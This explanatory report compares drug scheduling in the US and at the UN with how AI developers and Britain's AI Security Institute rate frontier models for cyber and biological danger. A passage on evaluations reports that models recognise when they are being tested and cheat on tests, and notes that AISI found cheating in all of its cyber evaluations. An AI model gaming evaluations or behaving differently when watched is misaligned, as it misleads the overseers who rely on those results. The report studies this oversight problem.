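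The supporters were partly responsible for the delay because they had asked for the appeal. But the appeal was about the DEA's own alleged bias, and the DEA decided how long the delay lasted. Mulrooney retired without hearing any testimony.

### Trump's order and the 1961 treaty

In an executive order of 18 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to "take all necessary steps to complete the rulemaking process" that would move marijuana to Schedule III, as quickly as federal law allowed. Unlike Biden, who had asked for a review, Trump specified the tier. But the health department had made its recommendation more than two years earlier, so Trump was ordering officials to act on an existing assessment.

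On 22 April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, cancelled Mulrooney's suspended hearing and announced a new one. The DEA said a new hearing would be faster. It added that Mulrooney had "indelibly imprinted the proceedings" with his rulings, including those on who could take part.

Blanche also ordered part of the change to take effect at once. The order put FDA-approved medicines containing marijuana, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence, in Schedule III from 28 April. It left recreational marijuana and all other unlicensed marijuana in Schedule I. The Justice Department cited the states' long experience of regulating medical marijuana and said the change would improve research and patient care.

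The legal basis was a rarely used part of the Controlled Substances Act, section 811(d)(1). It covers drugs that the United States must control under treaties in force on 27 October 1970, when the Act became law. The attorney general places such a drug in whichever schedule seems most appropriate for carrying out the treaty. He need not make the Act's usual findings or follow its usual procedures, which include the eight factors, the health department's evaluation and the hearing. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs covers cannabis, so Blanche could use the section if Schedule III was strict enough to meet the treaty's requirements. The 2024 legal opinion had concluded that it mostly was. Blanche kept the permit requirement for imports and exports to fill one remaining gap.

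The DEA's predecessor had cited the same treaty when it rejected NORML's petition in 1972. An appeals court ruled in that case in 1977 that the government must still ask for the health department's evaluation when the treaty leaves a choice of schedules. Blanche thought the Act's wording did not require this, but added that the 2023 evaluation met the requirement anyway. He wrote that he was free to ignore the department's recommendation and had chosen to follow it. The DEA had used the section in 2018 for a less disputed change, putting FDA-approved medicines made from cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating marijuana compound, in Schedule V.

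The resulting classification is odd, because a marijuana plant grown under a state medical licence is in Schedule III while an identical plant grown without one is in Schedule I. The health department had assessed marijuana as one drug, and its findings do not explain the split. Blanche justified it by citing the treaty's rules on production quotas and government purchase of crops, which he could satisfy more simply by leaving unlicensed marijuana in Schedule I. The split makes some sense as a measure of risk, since state licensees face inspections and must account for their stock, but nobody had assessed how much those safeguards reduce harm.

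Licensed businesses are no longer subject to a tax rule that stops sellers of Schedule I and II drugs from deducting ordinary business costs. The order also created a faster process for them to register with the DEA and supply medical marijuana legally under federal law.

Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana asked the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 May to cancel the order. They argue that Blanche followed an improper procedure, exceeded his powers under the Act, violated the treaty and acted arbitrarily. The treaty argument has some merit, because the convention requires prescriptions for dispensing such drugs to patients, while doctors in state programmes generally certify that a patient qualifies instead of writing a prescription. In June, Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) listed the states' case among several challenges before the court. Reason's *Medical marijuana rescheduling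 is legally puzzling but a 'huge win' for patients* (2026) also expressed doubts about the order's legal basis, although the libertarian magazine welcomed the change.

### The second hearing

The new hearing was about the 2024 proposal to move all marijuana to Schedule III. It began on 29 June 2026 and ended on 15 July, after 11 days of testimony before the DEA's chief administrative law judge, Derek Julius.

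This time the DEA admitted only opponents of the proposal as outside participants. NORML's *Judge Temporarily Stays Marijuana Rescheduling Proceedings* (2026) criticises the DEA for excluding NORML and other reform groups. The agency had a legal basis for this, because its regulations give a hearing to people whom a proposed rule would harm, not to groups that want the rule. Opponents could therefore test the government's case thoroughly, but nobody outside the government could argue for the change or say that Schedule III was still too strict. Patients, doctors and state regulators who favoured the change had to rely on DEA lawyers to present their evidence.

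Those lawyers did argue for it. In their 50-page closing brief of 17 August, they wrote that "Marijuana can no longer remain in Schedule I" and attacked the credibility of nearly every opposing witness. Seven opposing parties filed briefs the same day, as Cannabis Business Times' *DEA Makes Final Schedule III Case* reports. The National Drug and Alcohol Screening Association, for example, feared that truck drivers and air traffic controllers would escape drug testing for marijuana. Gordon's *Cannabis rescheduling hits key milestone* reports that opponents also said the DEA had ignored the drug's effects on mental health and driving.

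The government's most awkward witness was a DEA pharmacologist, who testified that marijuana fails every scientific test the agency uses to establish medical use, according to *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026) in The Drug Report, an outlet that opposes rescheduling. An FDA official who had overseen the 2023 review acknowledged under questioning that the FDA had used the newer test instead of the five-part one. The DEA's closing brief mentioned the pharmacologist once, while the opponents cited her 25 times (Hasse, *Marijuana Rescheduling*, 2026).

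She had been able to give evidence against her own agency's position in a public hearing, and the DEA published the transcript in August (Angell, 2026, *DEA Releases Full Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Transcript*). Anyone can read her conclusions, which was not true of the doubts that the National Institute on Drug Abuse raised about MDMA in 1984. But her evidence could have little effect on the result. A DEA lawyer told Julius that opponents could not use the hearing to challenge the adoption of the new test, according to Law360's *Marijuana Rescheduling Critics Assail Government's Standard*. If that is right, evidence that marijuana fails the five-part test would not have mattered legally. Lawn had treated Young's findings in much the same way in 1989.

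The government could reasonably decline to argue over a legal opinion that binds it, and an appeals court can review the test later. But a scientific hearing loses much of its value if the participants may not dispute the definition that decides the case. The DEA could have explained in its brief why it thought its own pharmacologist had asked the wrong question, so that Julius, and later a court, could weigh that explanation.

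### The watchdog's report

On 23 September the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on how the DEA and the FDA had scheduled drugs between 2020 and 2025. GAO found that the DEA "does not have any policies or procedures" telling staff how to evaluate or schedule a substance. The FDA also had no policies on how staff should evaluate drugs or develop recommendations. FDA officials told the auditors that it had never defined "potential for abuse", a phrase every schedule depends on, and that staff used "professional judgment" instead. GAO warned that these gaps could make future decisions inconsistent. All the agencies involved agreed with its recommendations.

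GAO also found that the DEA had asked for and considered the health department's evaluation of all 95 substances for which the law required one. In all 84 cases with a final rule, the DEA's decision matched the department's recommendation. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, stressed this agreement and noted that GAO made no finding about marijuana. But full agreement is reassuring only if the department reaches its own view, which it failed to do on MDMA in 1984. Without written procedures, outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened again.

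Opponents relied most on what FDA officials had told GAO about the two-part test. The officials called it "an additional framework" that "has not replaced other methods", and said that FDA approval remained the most straightforward way to establish medical use. The Drug Report overstated this in a headline claiming that the FDA had told GAO its own test "was never the standard". The officials did not reject the test, and if it is one of several sufficient methods, marijuana needs to pass only one. But the statements do hurt the government in another way, because an agency with several tests and no written rule for choosing between them can pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

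Three opponents who had testified asked Julius to reopen the hearing: the group DUID Victim Voices, the physician Kenneth Finn and the drug-screening association. He suspended the case on 29 September. The DEA was willing to add the report to the record but opposed further written argument (Angell, 2026, *DEA Is OK With Including New Report In Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing*). On 22 October, Julius refused new testimony and requests for documents but allowed both sides to submit briefs on what the report meant for marijuana (NORML, 2026, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*).

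In their final briefs, the DEA maintained that the report did not weaken its proposal, and the opponents argued that the process had been too flawed to support it (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 6 November 2026). Julius's recommendation will not bind the DEA. The parties will have 20 days to file objections, and Cole will then make the final decision (Cannabis Legalization News). If Julius recommends Schedule I, Cole can overrule him, as Lawn overruled Young.

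### Pressure towards a lower tier

Moving marijuana to a lower schedule is easy to defend. Nutt's 2010 British panel scored cannabis far below heroin, which is also in Schedule I, and below cocaine, which is in Schedule II. But a defensible result cannot show that the experts were free to reach a different one, because almost every politician who presses for a tier believes it is the right one. Gordon Brown, for example, thought he could defend a higher tier for cannabis in 2008. How officials treated the assessment is better evidence of whether the experts were free.

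The strongest ground for suspecting capture is that Biden requested the review before the health department reached its finding, and the department changed its test of medical use during that review. But there are innocent explanations for the change. The old five-part test demanded evidence that is hard to collect for a Schedule I plant that anyone can grow. The number of states with medical marijuana had also risen from 25 at the time of the 2016 refusal to 40 by 2026, and their programmes supplied evidence that the old test largely ignored. The department published its full reasoning, and its finding on abuse did not depend on the new test. It could have removed much of the suspicion by publishing marijuana's result under both tests and explaining why it preferred the newer one. Without that comparison, the public record is not enough to establish whether Biden's wishes influenced the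 choice.

Trump's order is less of a threat to the scientific assessment because the assessment was already finished. Supporters can fairly say that he made a slow agency act on its own government's scientific advice. The DEA had left an appeal without a timetable for almost a year, and nobody below the attorney general could force it to act. Unlike a DEA administrator, an elected president also answers to voters for the result. Under Marks's preferred reading of the Act, the health department's scientific findings should have bound the DEA from the start.

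Opponents can reply that an agency holds a hearing so that it can change its mind, and that Trump had announced the outcome before Julius heard a witness. The officials who will make the final decision work for Trump. He could have ended the delay by pressing the DEA to set a date, without naming Schedule III. The marijuana industry also stood to gain from the tax change, which is a reason for an independent check on the government's case. Julius may still provide that check, although the 2026 hearing left little room to dispute the test itself.

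The April order is the greater danger for later cases. Blanche chose to follow the health department, but he also claimed the power to set a schedule without consulting it. If the appeals court accepts that claim, a later attorney general could use the same section to return state-licensed marijuana to Schedule I, without new evidence or a hearing. State-licensed businesses would then be asking a court to undo a decision that had already taken effect, as Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana were in May.

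## The World Health Organization assesses, governments vote: drugs at the United Nations

Under two United Nations drug treaties, WHO assesses substances and governments decide how to schedule them. WHO asks its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, a group of outside scientists, to review a substance, and then recommends a schedule. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member governments, votes on the recommendation in Vienna. In December 2020 the Commission adopted only one of WHO's eight recommendations on cannabis. In March 2026 it accepted WHO's advice on three synthetic drugs with no votes against.

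### How far the findings bind governments

The 1961 treaty covers drugs with effects like those of cannabis, cocaine and opium. The 1971 treaty covers other mind-altering drugs, such as ecstasy. Under either treaty, a government or WHO can start a review by notifying the UN Secretary-General.

Under the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs can change a schedule only "in accordance with the recommendation" of WHO. According to *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), a guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, governments may accept or reject a change that WHO proposes but may not make a different one. They cannot add a drug that WHO has not recommended for control.

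The United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) gives governments more freedom to choose a drug's schedule. WHO's assessments are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the Commission may also weigh economic, social, legal and administrative factors. According to UNODC, governments must therefore accept WHO's medical findings and may not rely on rival ones, but they can choose a different schedule, or no control at all, because of the other factors.

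| | 1961 treaty | 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's options | accept or reject WHO's proposed change | accept it, choose another schedule, or refuse |
| Other factors it may weigh | none listed | economic, social, legal, administrative and others |
| Votes needed | a majority of those voting for or against | 36 of the 53 members |
| Start of the new controls | when each government receives notice | 180 days after notice |

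In 2015, a dispute over ketamine tested the 1971 wording. China wanted international controls, but WHO advised against them. *Scheduling in the international drug control system*, a paper from the Transnational Institute, which favours drug policy reform, explains that ketamine is often the only anaesthetic available in developing countries. The O'Neill Institute at Georgetown University described the question as whether "determinative" meant that governments had to follow WHO. The UN's *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015) concluded that the Commission could schedule ketamine despite WHO's objection. The Commission has not done so, and in March 2026 Kenya was still urging WHO to look at the drug again.

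The opinion leaves WHO with roughly the same role that Judge Coffin's court gave the American health department in the MDMA case, with authority over the science but not over the choice of schedule. A government that thinks the Commission has ignored the science can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but the Council is also made up of governments.

### Cannabis: eight recommendations and one success

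Confusingly, Schedule IV is the strictest tier of the 1961 treaty. It contains the Schedule I drugs that are especially liable to abuse and have no substantial medical advantage to offset this. Cannabis had been in Schedule IV, alongside heroin, for 59 years, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*.

In January 2019, after a review by its expert committee, WHO recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 treaty but keeping it in Schedule I. Four other recommendations would have moved THC from the 1971 treaty to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty. The last three covered cannabis extracts, certain THC medicines, and products made mainly of cannabidiol.

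The Commission first postponed the vote to give governments more time. In March 2020 it postponed the vote again, to December, and over the summer more than 600 experts from over 100 countries attended online meetings about the recommendations. Governments had some reason to be careful, since the changes were linked and involved two treaties. But the delay lasted almost two years, and WHO could not shorten it. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020) reports the results of the votes on 2 December 2020.

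| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Add dronabinol (a form of THC) to Schedule I of the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 |
| Remove cannabis extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 |
| State that cannabidiol products with at most 0.2% THC are exempt | 6 | 43 | 4 |

The other four recommendations depended on the dronabinol proposal, so they failed with it. The one recommendation that passed would have tied if a single government had changed sides. Under the 1971 treaty's two-thirds rule, it would have fallen nine votes short.

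Removing cannabis from Schedule IV had a modest legal effect. Cannabis remains subject to all the controls of Schedule I. Schedule IV had also required each government to take any special measures it thought necessary, and to ban the drug if it judged a ban the best way to protect public health. The change mainly withdrew an official statement that the drug's dangers outweighed its medical value.

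### How governments voted

The roll call published by the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021) shows that some governments voted alike. Twenty countries, including Russia, China, Japan, Brazil and Nigeria, voted against all four proposals. TNI's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy* reports that Russia had organised a bloc, with 15 voting members, that opposed any change to the scheduling of cannabis, arguing that it would cause confusion. Eleven of the twelve EU countries on the Commission also voted identically, supporting WHO on everything except cannabidiol.

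EU governments had adopted a common position in November 2020, but Hungary broke it by voting to keep cannabis in Schedule IV. In January 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Commission v Hungary (Rescheduling of cannabis)* (2026) that Hungary had breached EU law. EU law on drug trafficking defines a "drug" by reference to the UN treaties, so a vote in Vienna can change that law directly. The court ruled that only the EU as a whole may decide the position, so Hungary had no right to vote against it even if it found WHO's evidence unconvincing.

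The bloc that Russia organised had rejected any change, so the merits of a single recommendation could hardly affect its votes. Voting together is normal in diplomacy, and an alliance can agree on a position after reading the evidence carefully. In this case, however, the count of 27 to 25 does not represent 52 separate judgments of WHO's review.

Some countries do tie their vote to the advice of health officials. Under American law, the health department's recommendation binds the US delegate on votes under the 1971 treaty but not the 1961 treaty (FDA, *International Drug Scheduling*, 2026). Cannabis and coca fall mainly under the 1961 treaty, so the recommendation generally does not bind US votes on them.

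Delegates may briefly explain their votes, but they don't have to. Under the working protocol, a British home secretary who rejects the drug advisers' advice is expected to write to them with reasons. The Commission has no such custom when it rejects a recommendation under the 1961 treaty. The treaty also does not list the grounds that governments may consider.

### Coca leaf: a review that ended without a vote

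People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves and drunk coca tea for thousands of years. The leaf contains cocaine, usually less than 1% of its dry weight. WHO experts concluded in the early 1950s that chewing coca was a form of addiction, and the 1961 treaty put the leaf in Schedule I. Bolivia, with Colombia's support, asked for a new review in 2023, according to *WHO upholds coca leaf ban, defying evidence and ignoring Indigenous rights* (2025), a statement by the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network of groups that want drug laws reformed.

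WHO advertised openly for authors to write its review of the coca leaf and published their reports for governments to comment on, according to the CND Blog (2025), which covers UN drug meetings. Four teams spent more than a year on the literature. Jelsma and Walsh, who campaigned for the leaf's removal from the schedules, quote in *Coca Chronicles* the finding that the review "did not reveal evidence of clinically meaningful public health harms".

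The expert committee met in October 2025 and recommended keeping coca in Schedule I. In its reasons, which the FDA notice reprints, the committee accepted much of the reformers' case. It thought traditional chewing and tea posed no particularly serious risk to public health, although long-term safety was not well documented. It knew of no fatal overdose after traditional use. In a study of more than 1,300 people who had ever chewed coca, 2.3% met the criterion for dependence.

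The committee relied instead on the treaty's second ground for control, which covers a substance that is "convertible" into a listed drug. Under WHO's guidance, a substance is convertible if a clandestine manufacturer could transform it easily and profitably. A tonne of fresh leaves yields about 1.4 kilograms of cocaine base, and extracting it takes no special expertise. With world cocaine production up 34% in 2023, the committee feared that loosening controls on the leaf could be especially dangerous.

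Jelsma and Walsh object that "convertible" refers to precursors, chemicals whose molecules a manufacturer changes into a drug. The cocaine is already in the leaf, and solvents only separate it. The committee had never used the convertibility argument in its reviews of cannabis, khat, kratom or poppy straw. They add that the treaty's separate rules on growing coca would still apply if the leaf were removed from the schedules. Traffickers would also lose money extracting cocaine from legal exports, since a kilogram would require about 700,000 tea bags costing almost $90,000 and sells wholesale in Europe for around $20,000.

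The calculation works for tea bags but not for sacks of leaves bought near a farm, where traffickers now get their supply. The committee's reading also fits the everyday meaning of "convertible" and matches its 1992 conclusion. But the word's meaning in the treaty is a legal question, and the committee's members were specialists in subjects such as pharmacology and psychiatry. When the United States and Colombia asked about the legal reasoning, WHO answered that its lawyer had advised the committee, along with observers from UNODC and the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors compliance with the treaties. The definition of "convertible" determined the leaf's tier, as the definition of "accepted medical use" determined marijuana's in the American cases.

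WHO had proposed no change, so the Commission had nothing to vote on. At the March 2026 session the chair announced that no scheduling action was foreseen on coca, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). WHO (2026) later wrote that the Commission had "confirmed" the leaf's place in Schedule I, but the Commission had made no decision on it. Bolivia and Colombia could not propose removal themselves, because governments can only respond to a change that WHO recommends.

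### What the separation protects

When governments reject WHO's advice, they cannot rewrite it. All eight cannabis recommendations remain public, and the roll call lists every government that voted against them, so the override is easy to see. The findings on coca also remained public after the committee made its recommendation, so critics of that recommendation can quote them.

The experts have less protection. WHO's secretariat chose the fourteen experts who met in October 2025. By Jelsma and Walsh's account, it excluded anyone from the Andean region or with expertise on coca because they might have preconceived opinions. That is a legitimate worry, but IARC handles it better by letting specialists with conflicts of interest join the discussion but not the evaluation. WHO also rejected the idea of inviting an Indigenous expert or an observer from the UN human rights office, although UNODC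 and the INCB both had observers there. WHO depends on government funding, and a shortage of funds made the meeting shorter than usual. The long passages on social and human rights questions went into an annex that only the committee received.

In October 2025 the United States, France and Peru all spoke publicly against removing the coca leaf. Jelsma and Walsh think these statements clearly influenced the committee, because its argument about the cocaine market resembles theirs. That is weak evidence, since anyone looking at rising cocaine production might have the same fear. But the 1961 treaty gives governments a reason to focus on the committee. If they persuade its fourteen experts to recommend no change, the matter ends there, but if the committee recommends a change, they need a majority in Vienna to defeat it.

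The same treaty protects the INCB's thirteen members much better. They serve five-year terms, and the Economic and Social Council may dismiss a member only if that member no longer meets the treaty's conditions, such as impartiality, and nine members of the board recommend it. The 1971 treaty also requires the board to state the minority's views when it publishes a divided decision about a country's compliance. Neither treaty sets such rules for WHO's expert committee.

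### Proposals an AI body could borrow

Some proposals from critics of the drug system would also suit an international body that rated AI models. Jelsma and Walsh suggest a separate technical group of UN agencies and independent experts to resolve inconsistent definitions across the drug treaties. An AI body could similarly settle what its thresholds mean before assessing a particular company's model, when nobody would yet know whom a definition favoured.

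The Commission has also tried a different way of choosing experts. In March 2025 it set up a panel of 19 to recommend improvements to the drug control system. The Commission selects ten members, two from each regional group; the Secretary-General selects five, the INCB three and WHO one. No single official can fill the panel with allies, though governments still choose the majority. The panel also depends on donations. The secretariat estimated the full cost at about $900,000 and had pledges of about $486,000 by March 2026, enough for two in-person meetings without interpreters. A body that rated AI models would need a steadier budget, or the governments and companies with the most at stake could decide how much work it did.

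Bloc voting would be harder to avoid. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026) welcomes the end of the Commission's tradition of consensus because it leaves room for more ambitious policy, but also describes a more divided Commission. An AI body's well-supported rating could fail under the 1961 rules because governments had allied over another issue. Under the 1971 rules, governments would at least have to accept the technical findings while they argued about the consequences.

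Speed would matter more for AI than it does for most drugs. The Commission controlled the three synthetic drugs in March 2026, five months after the expert committee reviewed them, while cannabis took almost two years from recommendation to vote. For urgent cases, the 1961 treaty lets the Commission provisionally impose Schedule I controls on a new substance while WHO is assessing it. A similar power would help with a model that might be obsolete before an ordinary review finished. It would also let governments announce a tier before the experts had reported, and they would then be under pressure to defend it.

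## AI developers rate their own models, and Britain's institute checks some of them

The company that builds a frontier AI model usually tests it, judges how dangerous it is, assigns it a tier and chooses the safeguards. The United Nations drug system splits these roles between scientists, who assess, and governments, who decide. In autumn 2026 OpenAI put two of its models in its highest tier for cyberattack, and Anthropic decided that one of its models did not reach the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested both OpenAI models, but it needed OpenAI's permission to do so.

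### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a procedure that a developer publishes and promises to follow. The developer names the dangers it will track, sets one or more thresholds for each, and runs evaluations on its major new models. Staff compare the results with the thresholds and recommend a tier, which an executive accepts or rejects. The tier determines which safeguards the company needs before releasing the model or, in some cases, during development.

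OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The edition it adopted in April 2025 tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the building of better models. A model is rated "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, when the model could already be stolen or misused inside the company.

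Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company explained in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The policy also has a threshold for models that automate AI research. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model was not close to substituting for the company's own researchers. Anthropic separately rated the model's "alignment risk", the danger that it would act against its developer's intentions, as very low.

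These thresholds mostly describe hazard, in words rather than numbers. Somebody has to judge whether test results show that a model "meaningfully" helps a novice, much as officials had to judge what counted as an "accepted medical use" of marijuana.

### Who can overrule the rating

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee decides, and may reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, left the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to share it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

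The chief executive therefore has a role like that of the home secretary in British drug law, but outsiders see much less of the advice. Britain's drug advisers publish their reports, so readers can compare the advice with the decision. A system card can contain hundreds of pages of test results, but it presents the company's final view. If the advisory group had recommended a higher tier than the chief executive accepted, the public would probably learn of it only from the company or an employee willing to talk. The advisers also work for the company whose product they are grading.

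Competition also weakens the frameworks, because the duties attached to a tier depend partly on what competitors are doing. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Both firms have a reasonable argument, since a careful company that holds back may lose its customers to a careless one.

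Speed is the best argument for letting developers rate their own models. Britain's drug advisers took a year to review ketamine, while OpenAI reached its first conclusion about GPT-6 Astra within days of seeing the test results.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it said the model was its first to meet the threshold for critical cyber capabilities.

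A model counts as Critical for cyberattack under OpenAI's framework if it meets either of two definitions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes one as a model that, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them against "many well-protected systems", with no human directing the individual stages. The other, in the 2025 text, covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

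An outside firm's results were consistent with a large jump in ability but did not settle the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that include finding new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The definition leaves OpenAI to decide how well protected a system has to be, so a model that fails every Elite challenge might still count as able to break into "many well-protected systems".

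The rating led to stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its checkpoints (saved copies) and monitoring of how it uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Before the launch, OpenAI said that it would at first offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers, but it still released the model widely. OpenAI's strictest tier allows a general release if OpenAI considers its own safeguards good enough, whereas the strictest tier in American drug law keeps a substance off the ordinary market.

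A company that gives its model a high danger rating takes on burdens, which is some reason to believe the rating. But the rating also advertises a powerful product, so it partly serves the company's interests.

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Its earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. One of them required a 32-step attack on a simulated company. In spring 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

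For its next range, Zero Energy, AISI tried to build a network as a competent company would, without deliberately leaving a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI then ran three OpenAI models on the network, including a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that it tested from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release.

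| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no success | no success |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

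The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the figures do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Disabling the safeguards is right for this purpose, because the Critical threshold is about what a model can do, and safeguards can fail or be removed. The lack of defenders matters more, since a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The setup error is the most awkward issue, because the test was meant to show that a model could get in without a weakness to start from, and the error gave the model some access that the designers had not intended. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and the newer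 models succeeded every time, so the results show a real change in ability. They are weaker evidence of how the models would perform against an alert, well-defended target.

OpenAI had announced both ratings by the time AISI published its results on 1 December, so the institute was checking the company's own judgement against a threshold the company had written. The American scheme also singles out cyberattack, but the government makes the determination.

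### Anthropic's biology rating

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had not reached CB-2, the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. This judgment needs more checking than OpenAI's "Critical" rating, because it spares Anthropic any further duties the higher tier would bring.

Anthropic had for some time been growing less confident that its models fell below CB-2. When it released Mythos 5 earlier in the year, it called its finding that the model was below the threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. It again placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". The threshold separates significantly helping a capable team from functionally replacing that team's rarest expert, and no test result marks where one becomes the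 other.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model had not crossed the line, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His doubt seems well founded, because nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle the question, so developers have to rely on substitutes. Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview lists experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, two trials that measured how much it improved people's performance, and automated tests, only one of which was relevant to CB-2. Trials with people are the most informative of these methods but also the slowest, and new models arrive every few months.

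Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial outside the companies and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of working with a virus. About 5% of the AI group (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the other group (five people). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that AI made participants 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

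The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but so few people finished in either group that it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. It is relevant to CB-1, which concerns people with basic training, but provides little evidence about whether a 2026 model could substitute for a rare expert. The results, published in February 2026, came from models of the previous summer and were out of date by the time Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2.

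Other evaluations can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a reassuring result may not show how they would behave in real use. A model can also score well by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

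Some of Anthropic's safeguards did not depend on the CB-2 finding. The company sells its strongest models in two forms. At the time of Mythos 5.1, only vetted people and organisations had direct access to the Mythos version, and the general public got Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page still describes the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity as advanced enough to misuse. If the rating was wrong, the restricted access and biological safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic also seems not to fully trust a single line between safe and unsafe, which is sensible when it is this unsure where its models stand.

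### The institute's position

The institute began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under the prime minister Rishi Sunak. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament sets out its duties or protects its existence. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

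Ministers are entitled to set a research body's priorities, and an institute of limited size may do better with fewer subjects. But this change needed no parliamentary vote, whereas the home secretary would need Parliament to alter the statutory remit of Britain's drug advisers. Parliament is still worried about bias. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), warned of real damage to equality and privacy, and found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation.

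The institute also has no legal right to see a model. In May 2024 a Commons committee was concerned that the institute could not access some models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The institute later signed agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and worked voluntarily with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Westminster Brief, a government speaker told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

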